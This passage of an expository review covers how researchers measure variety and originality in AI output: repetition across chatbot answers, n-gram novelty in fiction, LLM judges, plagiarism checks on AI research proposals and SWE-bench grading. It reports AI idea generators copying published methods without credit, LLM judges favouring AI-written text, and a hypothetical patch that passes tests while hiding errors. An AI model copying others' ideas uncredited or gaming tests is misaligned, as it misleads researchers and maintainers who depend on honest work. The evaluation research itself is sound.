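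The network's errors add up, so the counts should not be read as literal numbers of ideas. If it misjudged one pair in five at random, a model that repeated a single idea ten times would appear to give about 2.0 distinct answers on average, and a model with ten different ideas about 5.5. The real scores extend beyond this range in both directions, so the network must make fewer errors than that in clear cases, such as near-identical answers. The counts are still safer for ranking models than for estimating how many ideas a user would see.

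Unlike most studies of this kind, NoveltyBench includes human answers. Eight of the researchers each answered 100 of the prompts, and their combined answers were more varied than those of most of the models. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper shows. This compares eight people with one model, and Zhang and colleagues accept that any one person would probably keep naming the same car. The comparison is still relevant for a chatbot that advises millions of people.

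Telling the models to be original increased variety only slightly. Repeatedly asking for a different answer, with the earlier answers still in context, raised the variety of the three models tested to roughly the human level. These models could therefore produce varied answers, but didn't when each request was independent.

Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025) group answers in a similar way in *Intent Factored Generation*, but they ask a language model whether two answers are paraphrases. They report consistent results with different judge models, but agreement between LLM judges is weak evidence that the judges agree with people.

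### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition on a much larger scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked more than 70 language models 100 open-ended questions based on real chatbot requests, and collected 50 answers per question from each model. Their main measure is the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, so they don't classify pairs of answers as the same or different.

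Among the 25 models reported in detail, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers were identical word for word, including a nine-word motto for a social media page, though the two models that wrote it both belong to the Qwen family.

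The study's 31,250 human annotations record how good people found an answer or which of two answers they preferred. The 25 people who judged each pair often disagreed about which answer was better, which is a reason to want varied answers. But the annotations don't record whether people would see two answers as the same, so they don't show that a similarity of 0.8 means repetition.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested what such a similarity means. Jiang and colleagues had given random pairs of answers, usually to different questions, as a reference point, and these pairs have similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing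 time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

They identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering embeddings and by having the language model Claude Fable 5 label the idea in each text. The median similarity between different ideas was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labelling. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. A program that treated any pair above 0.8 as a repeat, for instance to filter out duplicate research ideas, would therefore wrongly reject many distinct ideas.

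The Vendi score has the same problem if it uses these embeddings. If ten answers each gave a different idea but every pair had a similarity of 0.7, the score would be about 3.2. A developer might conclude that the answers contained only three ideas.

Some repetition remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs of different ideas. The comparison is rough because the 61.2% may refer to averages for whole questions rather than to single pairs, and because no person checked the labels that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide which ideas were different.

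Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each question and took the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models, which Jiang and colleagues see as a sign that models are hard to tell apart. The number would be one if each model's answers were quite distinct, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight therefore shows some overlap, but much less than interchangeable models would produce.

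### One metaphor for time

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers from 25 models in two dimensions, they saw two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this description. They had Claude Fable 5 label what time was compared to in 2,150 of the original study's answers, from 43 models, and in 750 new answers, from 15 mostly newer models.

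A river appeared in 90.2% of the original answers and 80.5% of the new ones, while weaving appeared in 3.3% and 13.6%. The rest were spread over many rarer metaphors, such as a thief or a glacier. So the answers did not form two clusters, but the labels show that they were strongly concentrated on one metaphor. Among the 617 new answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. This number uses the same formula as the Vendi score, with each metaphor's share in place of an eigenvalue.

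The example is also more extreme than most, because time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. But across all 12 topics and 15 models, answers from the same model still had an average similarity of 0.805, about the same as in the original study, so newer models had not removed the effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried five rewordings of the request. When one of these told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, effective rank, an embedding measure closely related to the Vendi score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2 for the pooled answers. The effective number of ideas, based on Claude's labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. An embedding measure can therefore nearly triple without clear evidence of more ideas. But the labels may have missed some real gains, because the share of answers that Claude could not classify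 roughly doubled, and unusual ideas may be the hardest to classify.

These results don't show whether the models are less varied than people would be, since people have also long used a river as a metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from crowdworkers, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use the data.

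## Fiction: word-sequence novelty and judged creativity

A varied set of stories can still be unoriginal. Researchers usually measure the originality of fiction by checking how many of a text's word sequences don't appear in existing writing. This assumes that original writers combine words in new ways.

### Searching trillions of words

The n-gram novelty of a phrase is how rare its word sequences are in a large collection of text, ideally the model's entire training data. Many companies keep their training data private, so *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used OLMo and OLMo-2, two language models with public training data. Their training sets contain 2.6 trillion and 4.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Infini-gram, a search program, can look up a sequence in a collection of this size within milliseconds.

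For each word in a phrase, the program finds the longest run of words just before it that occurs anywhere in the collection, and works out how often the word follows that run. If "went to the petrol" occurs 200 times and "station" follows it 150 times, "station" has a probability of 0.75. The phrase's score is its perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If a phrase has three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. A stock phrase in which every word is easy to predict scores close to 1.

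### The Creativity Index

The Creativity Index estimates how little of a text someone could piece together from snippets on the web. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, calculated it using a collection of 900 million web documents. A word counts as unique at length L if the collection contains no run of L or more words from the text that includes that word. The index is the sum or average of the shares of unique words at several lengths.

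Suppose a 20-word sentence contains one seven-word run from the web and no other match of five words or more. At lengths 5, 6 and 7, only the other 13 words are unique, so the share of unique words is 0.65. From length 8 upwards, every word is unique, so the share is 1. The average share is 0.65 over lengths 5 to 7, but 0.85 over lengths 5 to 11.

The search is fast because every part of a matching run also matches. The program can therefore move through the text from left to right without going back, and needs at most two look-ups per word. A famous work that is already in the collection would score zero, so Lu, Sclar and colleagues removed from it any document that copied or quoted the work before scoring it.

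Professional authors and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than the language models of the time. Training on human preferences, a common step in making a chatbot, lowered the models' scores by 30.1%. This is an early hint that the index and popular taste may diverge, although such training covers much more than fiction.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues report that classic literature scored 21.6% higher on the index than popular young-adult fiction, and *The Hunger Games* 35.4% higher than *Twilight*. They did not compare the index with people's ratings of creativity. Many readers might agree with these rankings, but the classics may have scored higher partly because their old-fashioned phrasing is rare on the web.

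The choice of sequence lengths also matters in practice. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, scored 150 plots written by people and 150 written by language models. Over lengths 5 to 7, the human plots averaged 0.72 and the AI plots 0.53. Over lengths 5 to 11, the averages were 0.87 and 0.78, which roughly halved the gap.

The researchers had labelled all the human plots creative and all the AI plots uncreative, so even the larger gap shows only that the index can separate human plots from AI plots. The index could not separate unconventional solutions to practical problems from conventional ones (0.76 against 0.75), because an unusual idea doesn't need unusual wording. An old idea in new words would also get a high score, which is a particular concern with research proposals.

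### What 26 professional writers marked

Saakyan and colleagues tested n-gram novelty against the judgement of 26 professional writers. They took 50 passages of about 400 words each from *New Yorker* fiction. OLMo or OLMo-2 then wrote a counterpart to each from a one-sentence summary, imitating the author's style. A program split all 100 passages at punctuation marks and highlighted about half of the resulting expressions, favouring those with new word sequences.

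For each highlighted expression, the writers judged whether it made sense on its own, whether it fit the passage, and whether it was novel, meaning unusual, surprising or original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The writers could also mark other expressions they found creative. Including a small follow-up on newer models, the study collected 8,618 annotations of highlighted expressions.

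Expressions with higher n-gram novelty were more likely to be judged creative. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of this judgement by 1.96. Yet among the most novel quarter of expressions, about 91% of judgements were "not creative".

These two results are compatible because creative expressions are rare. The odds of a creative judgement are the probability that an expression is judged creative divided by the probability that it is not. The following figures come from the study's statistical model and assume a human-written expression, a typical writer and a typical passage.

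| N-gram novelty | Odds of a creative judgement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.037 | 3.6% |
| One standard deviation above | 0.073 | 6.8% |
| Two standard deviations above | 0.142 | 12.5% |

Each additional standard deviation of novelty nearly doubles the odds that the writer will find an expression creative, but at two standard deviations above average the chance is still only one in eight. Under the same model, an expression would have to be about 4.9 standard deviations above average to have an even chance. The most unusual expressions that the paper quotes are about 2.4 above.

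N-gram novelty could still help an editor decide what to read first. Of the 1,384 different expressions in the most novel quarter, about 290 (21%) impressed at least one writer. The whole study had 605 such expressions, so an editor who read only the most novel quarter would find roughly half of them. A quarter of the 605 had below-average novelty.

The 91% figure depends partly on how the researchers counted. They counted an expression as "not creative" if a writer had neither rated nor marked it, which nearly doubled the number of judgements. The writers may have overlooked some of these expressions.

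The writers also disagreed more than the paper's agreement score suggests. The score for novelty was 0.78 out of 1, which means that two writers gave the same answer about 89% of the time. But only 7% of answers were "novel", so two writers labelling at random at that rate would agree about 87% of the time. The creative judgements show the same pattern. About three writers judged each expression, and 9% of their judgements in the most novel quarter were "creative". In that quarter, 21% of expressions had at least one "creative" judgement, which is close to the 24% or so expected if the writers had chosen at random, and well above the 9% expected if they had always agreed. No metric could predict single judgements well when the writers so rarely picked the same expressions.

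### Common words that work and rare words that don't

A writer found the expression "Even when you're here, you're not here" creative in a human-written story. Its word sequences are among the most common in the study, but in context it shows how distant the narrator is from his partner. Conversely, OLMo-2's "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" is a very rare sequence, but a writer objected that it mixes metaphors.

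In OLMo-2's text, the odds that an expression fitted its passage fell by about 38% for each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty. The odds fell by about 16% in OLMo's text, and novelty had no effect in human text. The OLMo estimate is too uncertain to show that the effect really differed from that in human text.

The effect on OLMo-2 was small in absolute terms. In the study's statistical model, the share of OLMo-2's expressions that a typical writer would find out of place rises from 1.3% at average novelty to 3.2% at two standard deviations above average. But using n-gram novelty as a training reward would push the generator towards the expressions most likely to be out of place.

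In the follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 wrote five passages each. The odds that a writer would find one of their expressions creative were about half those for human text. Novelty again seemed to be associated with poorer fit, but with so few passages this could be due to chance.

Some of the expressions that were judged creative but scored low on novelty are suspicious. One writer admired a simile in which a fallen pine bough lay on a roof "like the severed hand of a giant", yet its n-gram novelty was well below average, though such an odd image would normally be rare. The story itself may have been in the training data, which would make every word easy to predict. Saakyan and colleagues had checked for copies but missed two passages, which they then had to exclude from the main analysis. If others remained, the study overstates how often creative expressions use common word sequences.

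### Seven metrics and 200 stories

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested the Creativity Index on whole stories. They took 100 human stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrote 20 stories from other prompts on the forum. Readers rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as originality, surprise, fluency and overall creativity, without knowing who had written it.

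The Creativity Index had a Spearman correlation of only 0.07 with rated creativity, and no more than 0.11 with any of the other ten qualities. The six other metrics did little better. One was perplexity, calculated here from a language model's predictions instead of counts in a collection. It correlated at −0.23 with effectiveness, so readers tended to rate predictable text as slightly more effective. The highest positive correlation was 0.29, between a measure of repetitive grammar and how elaborate a story seemed.

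Noise in the ratings cannot explain the index's poor result. Each story had only 2.2 ratings on average, so the highest achievable correlation must be well below 1. But even if single ratings had a reliability of just 0.2, that maximum would be about 0.6, far above the observed 0.07. With 200 stories, chance could move the result by about 0.14 in either direction, so the true correlation could be modest but not strong.

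Translation is a more serious problem. About 91% of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers, and readers could choose to read each story in Italian or English. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who chose those versions read human plots in a machine's phrasing and did not see the English word sequences that the index scores. This could have weakened the correlation and made the two groups of stories seem more alike.

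### Two verdicts on LLM judges

Both studies also tried an LLM judge, but they reached different conclusions. Saakyan and colleagues gave GPT-5 instructions similar to those the writers received, with some examples, and asked it to list the novel expressions in a passage. They scored its lists with F1, a measure out of 100 that rises when a model finds the writers' choices and falls when it adds others. GPT-5 scored about 41, compared with 10 for expressions chosen at random. It was much worse at finding expressions that did not fit, scoring about 14, compared with 2 for random choices.

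They then tested whether GPT-5's lists could predict which of two passages experts would prefer. One passage in each pair was by a trained writer and the other by a language model, both imitating the same famous author. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between the two passages' rates of novel expressions multiplied the odds of preference by 1.88. The figure for the Creativity Index was 1.66.

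GPT-5's lists explained the experts' choices only slightly better than the index did, scoring 471.2 to the index's 473.1 on the paper's measure of fit, where lower is better. When the researchers used both predictors together, neither had a clear effect of its own.

Tutone and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, and asked it to grade each story on the same 11 qualities. These are some of the average scores:

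| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People rated the two groups about equally. Only elaboration and authenticity showed a significant difference, in favour of the AI stories. The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity and five other qualities, so its scores could not help anyone choose between them. On the human stories, its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. (These figures use Kendall's measure, which usually gives smaller values than Spearman's.)

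The paper concludes that the judge is strongly biased towards AI stories. The creativity scores alone do not show this, because the judge's gap of 0.10 points is no larger than people's gap of 0.11. The judge also favoured AI stories more than people did on nine of the other ten qualities, which is better evidence of bias. The paper calls this self-preference, but the judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories, so a general preference for AI text is a more accurate description.

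The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Saakyan and colleagues | Tutone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Pairs of passages, one human and one AI | Single stories |
| Human reference | 450 choices by expert writers | 441 sets of ratings by readers of mixed backgrounds |
| Judge model | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Judge's task | List novel expressions | Grade each quality from 1 to 5 |
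| Outcome | Lists helped to predict experts' choices | Weak agreement on human stories, top marks for AI stories |

The results are compatible. Saakyan and colleagues' experiment supports having a strong model identify novel expressions as a way to predict which of two passages experts will prefer. It does not show that GPT-5 could grade a single story. Tutone and colleagues' experiment is good evidence against using Llama's grades to compare recent AI stories, but it provides little evidence about stronger judges or other ways of using them.

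### The scale, the model and the question

Lu, Liu and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade the 300 plots and concluded that its judgements were little better than random guessing. They had counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three plots passed, all written by humans.

Yet the judge's average score was 2.69 for human plots and 2.02 for AI plots. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen human plot would beat a randomly chosen AI plot about three times in four. The judge therefore ranked the plots fairly well, but its scores fell in the wrong part of the scale, the same fault that Lyu and Thompson found with workplace tasks. The higher average for human plots also shows that not all LLM judges favour AI text.

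Agreement with human raters also depends on which model is the judge. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed well with human raters, while GPT-4o agreed less and in one case ranked texts in the opposite direction. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the answer. Lu, Liu and colleagues asked a judge whether a solution was "conventional" and whether it was "unconventional", and the two answers contradicted each other in about 20% of cases.

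The most favourable result for numerical grades comes from *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o and nine students graded short science fiction stories on five qualities, such as the depth of the characters and the logic of the imagined world. The Pearson correlation between GPT-4o's grades and the students' average ranged from 0.61 to 0.69. Averaging nine ratings removes much of the noise that affected Tutone and colleagues' data, and the questions were narrower than "is it creative?". But all the stories came from one small model, so the study could not show whether GPT-4o favours AI text over human text.

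Judges do best on concrete questions. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) tested a judge on questions about features such as a story's genre, tone and completeness. The judge agreed with the annotators' combined answers 89.9% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 91.6% of the time.

### Experts, other readers and the preference for AI text

Whether a preference for AI text is an error depends on whose judgement the judge is supposed to replace. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, had people and now outdated models write stories of about five sentences around three given words. These are the average creativity ratings out of 5:

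| Raters | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The LLM judges shared the non-experts' preference, but more strongly. They agreed closely with each other but not with the experts. Non-experts and LLM judges gave higher ratings to stories with a larger number of different words, while experts favoured stories whose embeddings were far from those of the other stories. The experts' ratings may not support using embedding distance to measure originality, because the analysis pooled human and AI stories. The human stories were both more distinct and more popular with experts, so the distance may mainly indicate whether a human or an AI wrote the story.

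The experts, psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, correctly guessed 94% of the time whether the author was human. They may have marked down stories they recognised as AI. Recognition does not always have that effect, since non-experts guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the AI stories.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists six earlier comparisons of human and AI writing, and AI writing did worse than human writing only in the two that used literary experts. This split between literary experts and other readers may partly explain why the Creativity Index matched the judgements of Saakyan and colleagues' experts to some extent but hardly matched those of Tutone and colleagues' readers.

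Expert opinion can also change as models improve. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. Experts preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons when the models worked from prompts, but preferred the AI version in 62% after the models were further trained on an author's complete works. Non-experts preferred the AI versions in both cases. A judge that always favoured AI text, without reading it, would therefore usually have disagreed with the experts in the first case and agreed with them in the second.

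LLM judges' preference for AI writing can be extreme outside fiction too. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews above AI-written ones. An LLM judge scored the human reviews 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490, on a chess-style scale where a gap that size means the higher-rated side is almost certain to win a head-to-head comparison.

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) paired ten prize-winning short stories with AI stories on the same themes. Readers who did not know the source found the AI stories kitschier, even when they liked them better. An LLM judge could therefore accurately predict which stories these readers enjoyed but not which ones they considered well written.

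## Research proposals: duplicate filters and plagiarism detectors

A research proposal can copy an earlier paper's method without repeating any of its sentences. Originality depends on the idea rather than the wording, so developers try to detect repeated ideas with embeddings, literature searches and LLM judges. Human judgements are also less reliable here, because raters can recognise a copy only if they know or find the earlier paper.

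### Removing repeats from 4,000 ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared researchers' ideas with those of a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model now long out of date. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as reducing social bias. For each topic, the program looked up existing papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. Its prompt listed the titles of its earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.

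To remove near-duplicates, the researchers embedded each idea and computed its cosine similarity to every earlier idea on the topic. They counted an idea as a duplicate if any similarity was above 0.8, a threshold they chose by inspecting pairs of ideas themselves. About 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, remained.

The threshold is rough. Many readers would call both of the following pairs of proposals repeats, but only one pair counted as duplicates. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both borrow from physics the idea of being in several states at once, and use it to make a model consider several answers. Their similarity was 0.77, so they counted as different ideas. Two proposals named after fractals, which both break a question into ever smaller parts and estimate the model's confidence in each, scored 0.81 and counted as duplicates.

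The filter can also discard new ideas, because different ideas on the same topic can have a similarity above 0.8, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with chatbot answers. Such false matches may be rarer among research proposals, but even a tiny error rate matters when each idea is compared with thousands of others. If one in 1,000 pairs of different ideas scored above 0.8, independently of the others, an idea compared with 3,000 earlier ones would have about a 95% chance of at least one false match. The number of ideas left after filtering, 200, is therefore not a reliable count of the program's distinct ideas.

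The share of ideas that survive also falls as the program writes more, because there are more earlier ideas that a new one could match. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) used the same program to write only 500 ideas, and 138 of them (28%) survived.

### Blind ratings of novelty

Si and colleagues then asked 79 researchers to rate full proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. A language model had rewritten all the proposals in one style so that the prose would not reveal the source. Each group contained 49 proposals.

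| Source | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4.84 |
| AI, ranked highest by the program | 5.64 |
| AI, chosen by one of the study's authors | 5.81 |

On this scale, 5 means an idea differs from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and 6 means it probably differs enough. The AI ideas' lead was statistically significant whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point.

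The reviewers often disagreed about individual proposals. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the proposals. The other half agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best LLM judge matched the reviewers' average scores 53.3% of the time.

The review form encouraged reviewers to search for related work but did not require it. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to an earlier paper as evidence that the idea was not new. But a review took only 32 minutes on average and covered four scores besides novelty. One reviewer praised an idea as "one that I have not heard of before", a judgement that depends on what the reviewer knew as well as on the idea.

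### Experts who looked for the sources

Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to presume that each AI-written document was plagiarised and to look for the papers it came from. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (a method that matched an earlier one part by part). A score of 4 meant that the document had borrowed a significant part of its method.

The 50 documents included 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' program. The other 14 were published examples from that program and from the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. When an expert reported copying, Gupta and Pruthi asked the supposed source's authors whether they agreed.

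The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a score of 4 or 5, and the source authors confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all documents). Gupta and Pruthi report that another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work. Only two documents were completely novel. None of the copied documents credited its source.

The 24% is uncertain because, with a sample of 50 documents, sampling error means the true rate could be from about 14% to 37%. The first author, who counts as one of the 13 experts, had also examined ten of the published examples during early exploration and found heavy copying in six. If the source authors confirmed all six, the rate among the other 40 documents was 15%.

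### Objections to the plagiarism study

Peer reviewers objected that experts who presume plagiarism may see it where there is none. Gupta and Pruthi replied that programmers who expect bugs also find more of them, and that others can then confirm each bug. The comparison is only partly convincing, because anyone can confirm a bug by running the program, but whether two methods are the same is a matter of degree. The source authors also had an interest in being credited.

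Another objection was that only one expert rated each of the 36 new proposals, so the study cannot show how often two experts would agree. Each expert also chose three of five proposals to suit their specialism, which probably helped them find sources that a less well-matched expert might have missed.

The most serious objection was that the experts examined no human-written proposals. In reply, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to extract concerns about plagiarism from the peer reviews of 990 papers submitted to four conferences in 2016 and 2017. Reviewers raised serious concerns about 0.8% to 6.3% of the papers, depending on the conference. But those reviewers had not been looking for copying, and Gupta and Pruthi's main argument is that people miss copying when they aren't looking for it. In a fair comparison, experts would search just as suspiciously for the sources of human proposals.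 Some would turn out to be copies, as Si and colleagues found when they had to exclude one of their original 50 human ideas for essentially paraphrasing the abstract of an existing paper.

The AI Scientist's developers responded that many of the overlaps were citation omissions of a kind that human authors also commonly make. That may be a reasonable defence against a charge of misconduct, but it doesn't make an already published method original.

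The high novelty ratings and the high rate of copying are compatible, because the two groups of experts had different instructions. A rough calculation shows how much undetected copying could have inflated the AI ideas' scores. Suppose that 24% of the AI ideas in the blind study were copies that deserved a 2 but received the AI average of 5.64. Correcting those scores would lower the AI average to 0.76 × 5.64 + 0.24 × 2 = 4.77, just below the human average of 4.84. If the copies deserved a 3, the AI average would be 5.01, still slightly above the human average. The calculation assumes that none of the human ideas were copies.

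### Rating the ideas again after trying them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested the blind ratings in another way in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out and then wrote short papers. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method. Fifty-eight reviewers then rated the papers and code without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed each idea.

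| Rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas then scored lower than the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 ideas, these final differences could be due to chance.

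The fall in effectiveness scores is easy to explain, since the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work and the second group saw the results. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain because the methods had not changed. Reviewers may have recognised earlier work more easily in a finished paper. They may also have marked down everything about a project with poor results, which is consistent with the high correlation between the overall score and all the other scores in the second round. The follow-up is therefore weak evidence that the first reviewers had missed copying.

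It is better evidence that ratings of a proposal poorly predict how the research will turn out. On most measures, an idea's score before the work correlated only weakly with its score afterwards, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was negative. Some of this weakness must come from noise in the ratings. All the ideas were about prompting, so the result may not hold for other kinds of research.

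### Why automatic detectors miss copied ideas

To test detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had the language model GPT-4o write 480 plagiarised proposals, each based on a single existing paper. They tested two language models as judges, first with a literature search and then with the source paper supplied. They also tested OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from scientific papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker.

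| Detector | Copies detected |
|---|---|
| Language models given the source paper | 88.8% and 89.0% |
| Language models with a literature search | 51.3% and 68.5% |
| OpenScholar | 0% |
| Turnitin | 0% |

The models usually recognised a copy when they had the right paper to compare it with, so the main difficulty was finding that paper. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the test didn't measure false alarms, and a program that called everything plagiarised would have scored 100%. Proposals that combine methods from several papers could be harder to detect than the ones tested.

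Si and colleagues' program included a similar check. It retrieved the ten papers most relevant to each proposal, and a language model rejected the proposal if any described an equivalent idea. This check and a feasibility test together removed only about 1% of the proposals. The same program produced most of the documents that Gupta and Pruthi's experts examined for copying.

A search can fail when a proposal describes an existing method in new terms. Suppose a published paper asks a model the same question several times and treats agreement between the answers as a sign of confidence, and a new proposal "gathers parallel echoes and measures their harmony". The method is the same, but a search for the proposal's key terms would probably return papers about sound. The unusual wording would also raise the proposal's n-gram novelty. One of Gupta and Pruthi's real cases involved a "resonance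 graph", a name that hardly helps a reader find the earlier method. The database check for crystals has a similar weakness, because one material can have several descriptions.

Embeddings reduce this problem but do not remove it. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* (2025) gives an example in which a paraphrase of an idea has lower text similarity to the original than some quite different ideas do. A search that returns only the closest matches could therefore miss the paper that contains the original idea.

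A clean result from a plagiarism checker is weak evidence of originality. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three checkers found no plagiarism in the abstracts of the best AI-written papers. But when the researchers read the papers, they found mostly small variations on existing algorithms, with some new elements. *More of the same?* (2026), which looks for similar passages in scientific papers, acknowledges that its method measures similarity of text, not ideas, and cannot identify sources that a writer has heavily transformed.

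### Detectors that search the literature

Newer systems try to improve the search. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* had a language model rephrase many ideas, then trained a search network to match each idea with its rephrased version. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) searches by keywords and snippets of text, filters the results with embeddings, and has a language model rank the remaining papers by how well they match separate aspects of the idea. The model then judges novelty using examples labelled by experts.

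*OpenNovelty* (2026) compares a paper with related work and flags copied or reworded passages of at least 30 words. It checks these passages against the original texts but leaves people to judge them, because an overlap can have an innocent explanation, such as one paper being an extended version of the other.

Finding the right papers does not guarantee a sound judgement of an idea's novelty. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that the reasons language models give are systematically inconsistent with their final judgements.

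The human judgements used to test such systems also have gaps. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) builds a benchmark from peer reviewers' arguments about novelty, keeping only those that a language model can trace to the idea or to related papers. This removes unsupported criticism but cannot add a source that the reviewers missed, so a detector that correctly identified copying from that source could score lower as a result.

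Newer language models may copy less. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals written using DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 1,136 human papers from 2026. An automatic judge checked whether earlier papers contained each document's problem, motivation, approach or research plan. The human papers repeated an earlier approach or plan many times more often than the AI proposals, but the two groups' rates of repetition were much closer for problems and motivations.

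This is evidence against the view that AI proposals are mostly restatements, though it comes from a different model and a different test. It also depends on the judge seeing the right earlier papers. Human researchers usually describe their methods in their field's standard terms, which makes the earlier papers easier to find. If the AI proposals used more unusual terms, the same search would miss more of the earlier papers, and the proposals would look more original than they are.

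## Software patches: passing tests and maintainers' approval

Programmers write tests, small programs that run part of the code and check that the result is correct, and rerun them whenever the code changes. Developers of AI coding models use such tests to grade patches, which are proposed changes to the code. In an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and try to improve, the maintainers decide which patches to merge into the project. Passing the tests is therefore a proxy for a maintainer's approval. Tests measure validity, as a solver does for game levels, but a maintainer also wants code that other programmers can read and change later.

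### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, such as a user's bug report, that a human programmer later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch.

A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. Tests in the first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

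Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, and the human fix makes it return 0. One test might check that an empty list gives 0, and another that the average of 2 and 4 is still 3. A patch that returns 0 whenever anything goes wrong would pass both. But it would also return 0 for a list that contains a word by mistake, hiding an error the programmer needs to know about. The tests can also be too strict. If the issue mentions only the crash, returning "no value" for an empty list is a reasonable fix, but it would fail the test that expects 0.

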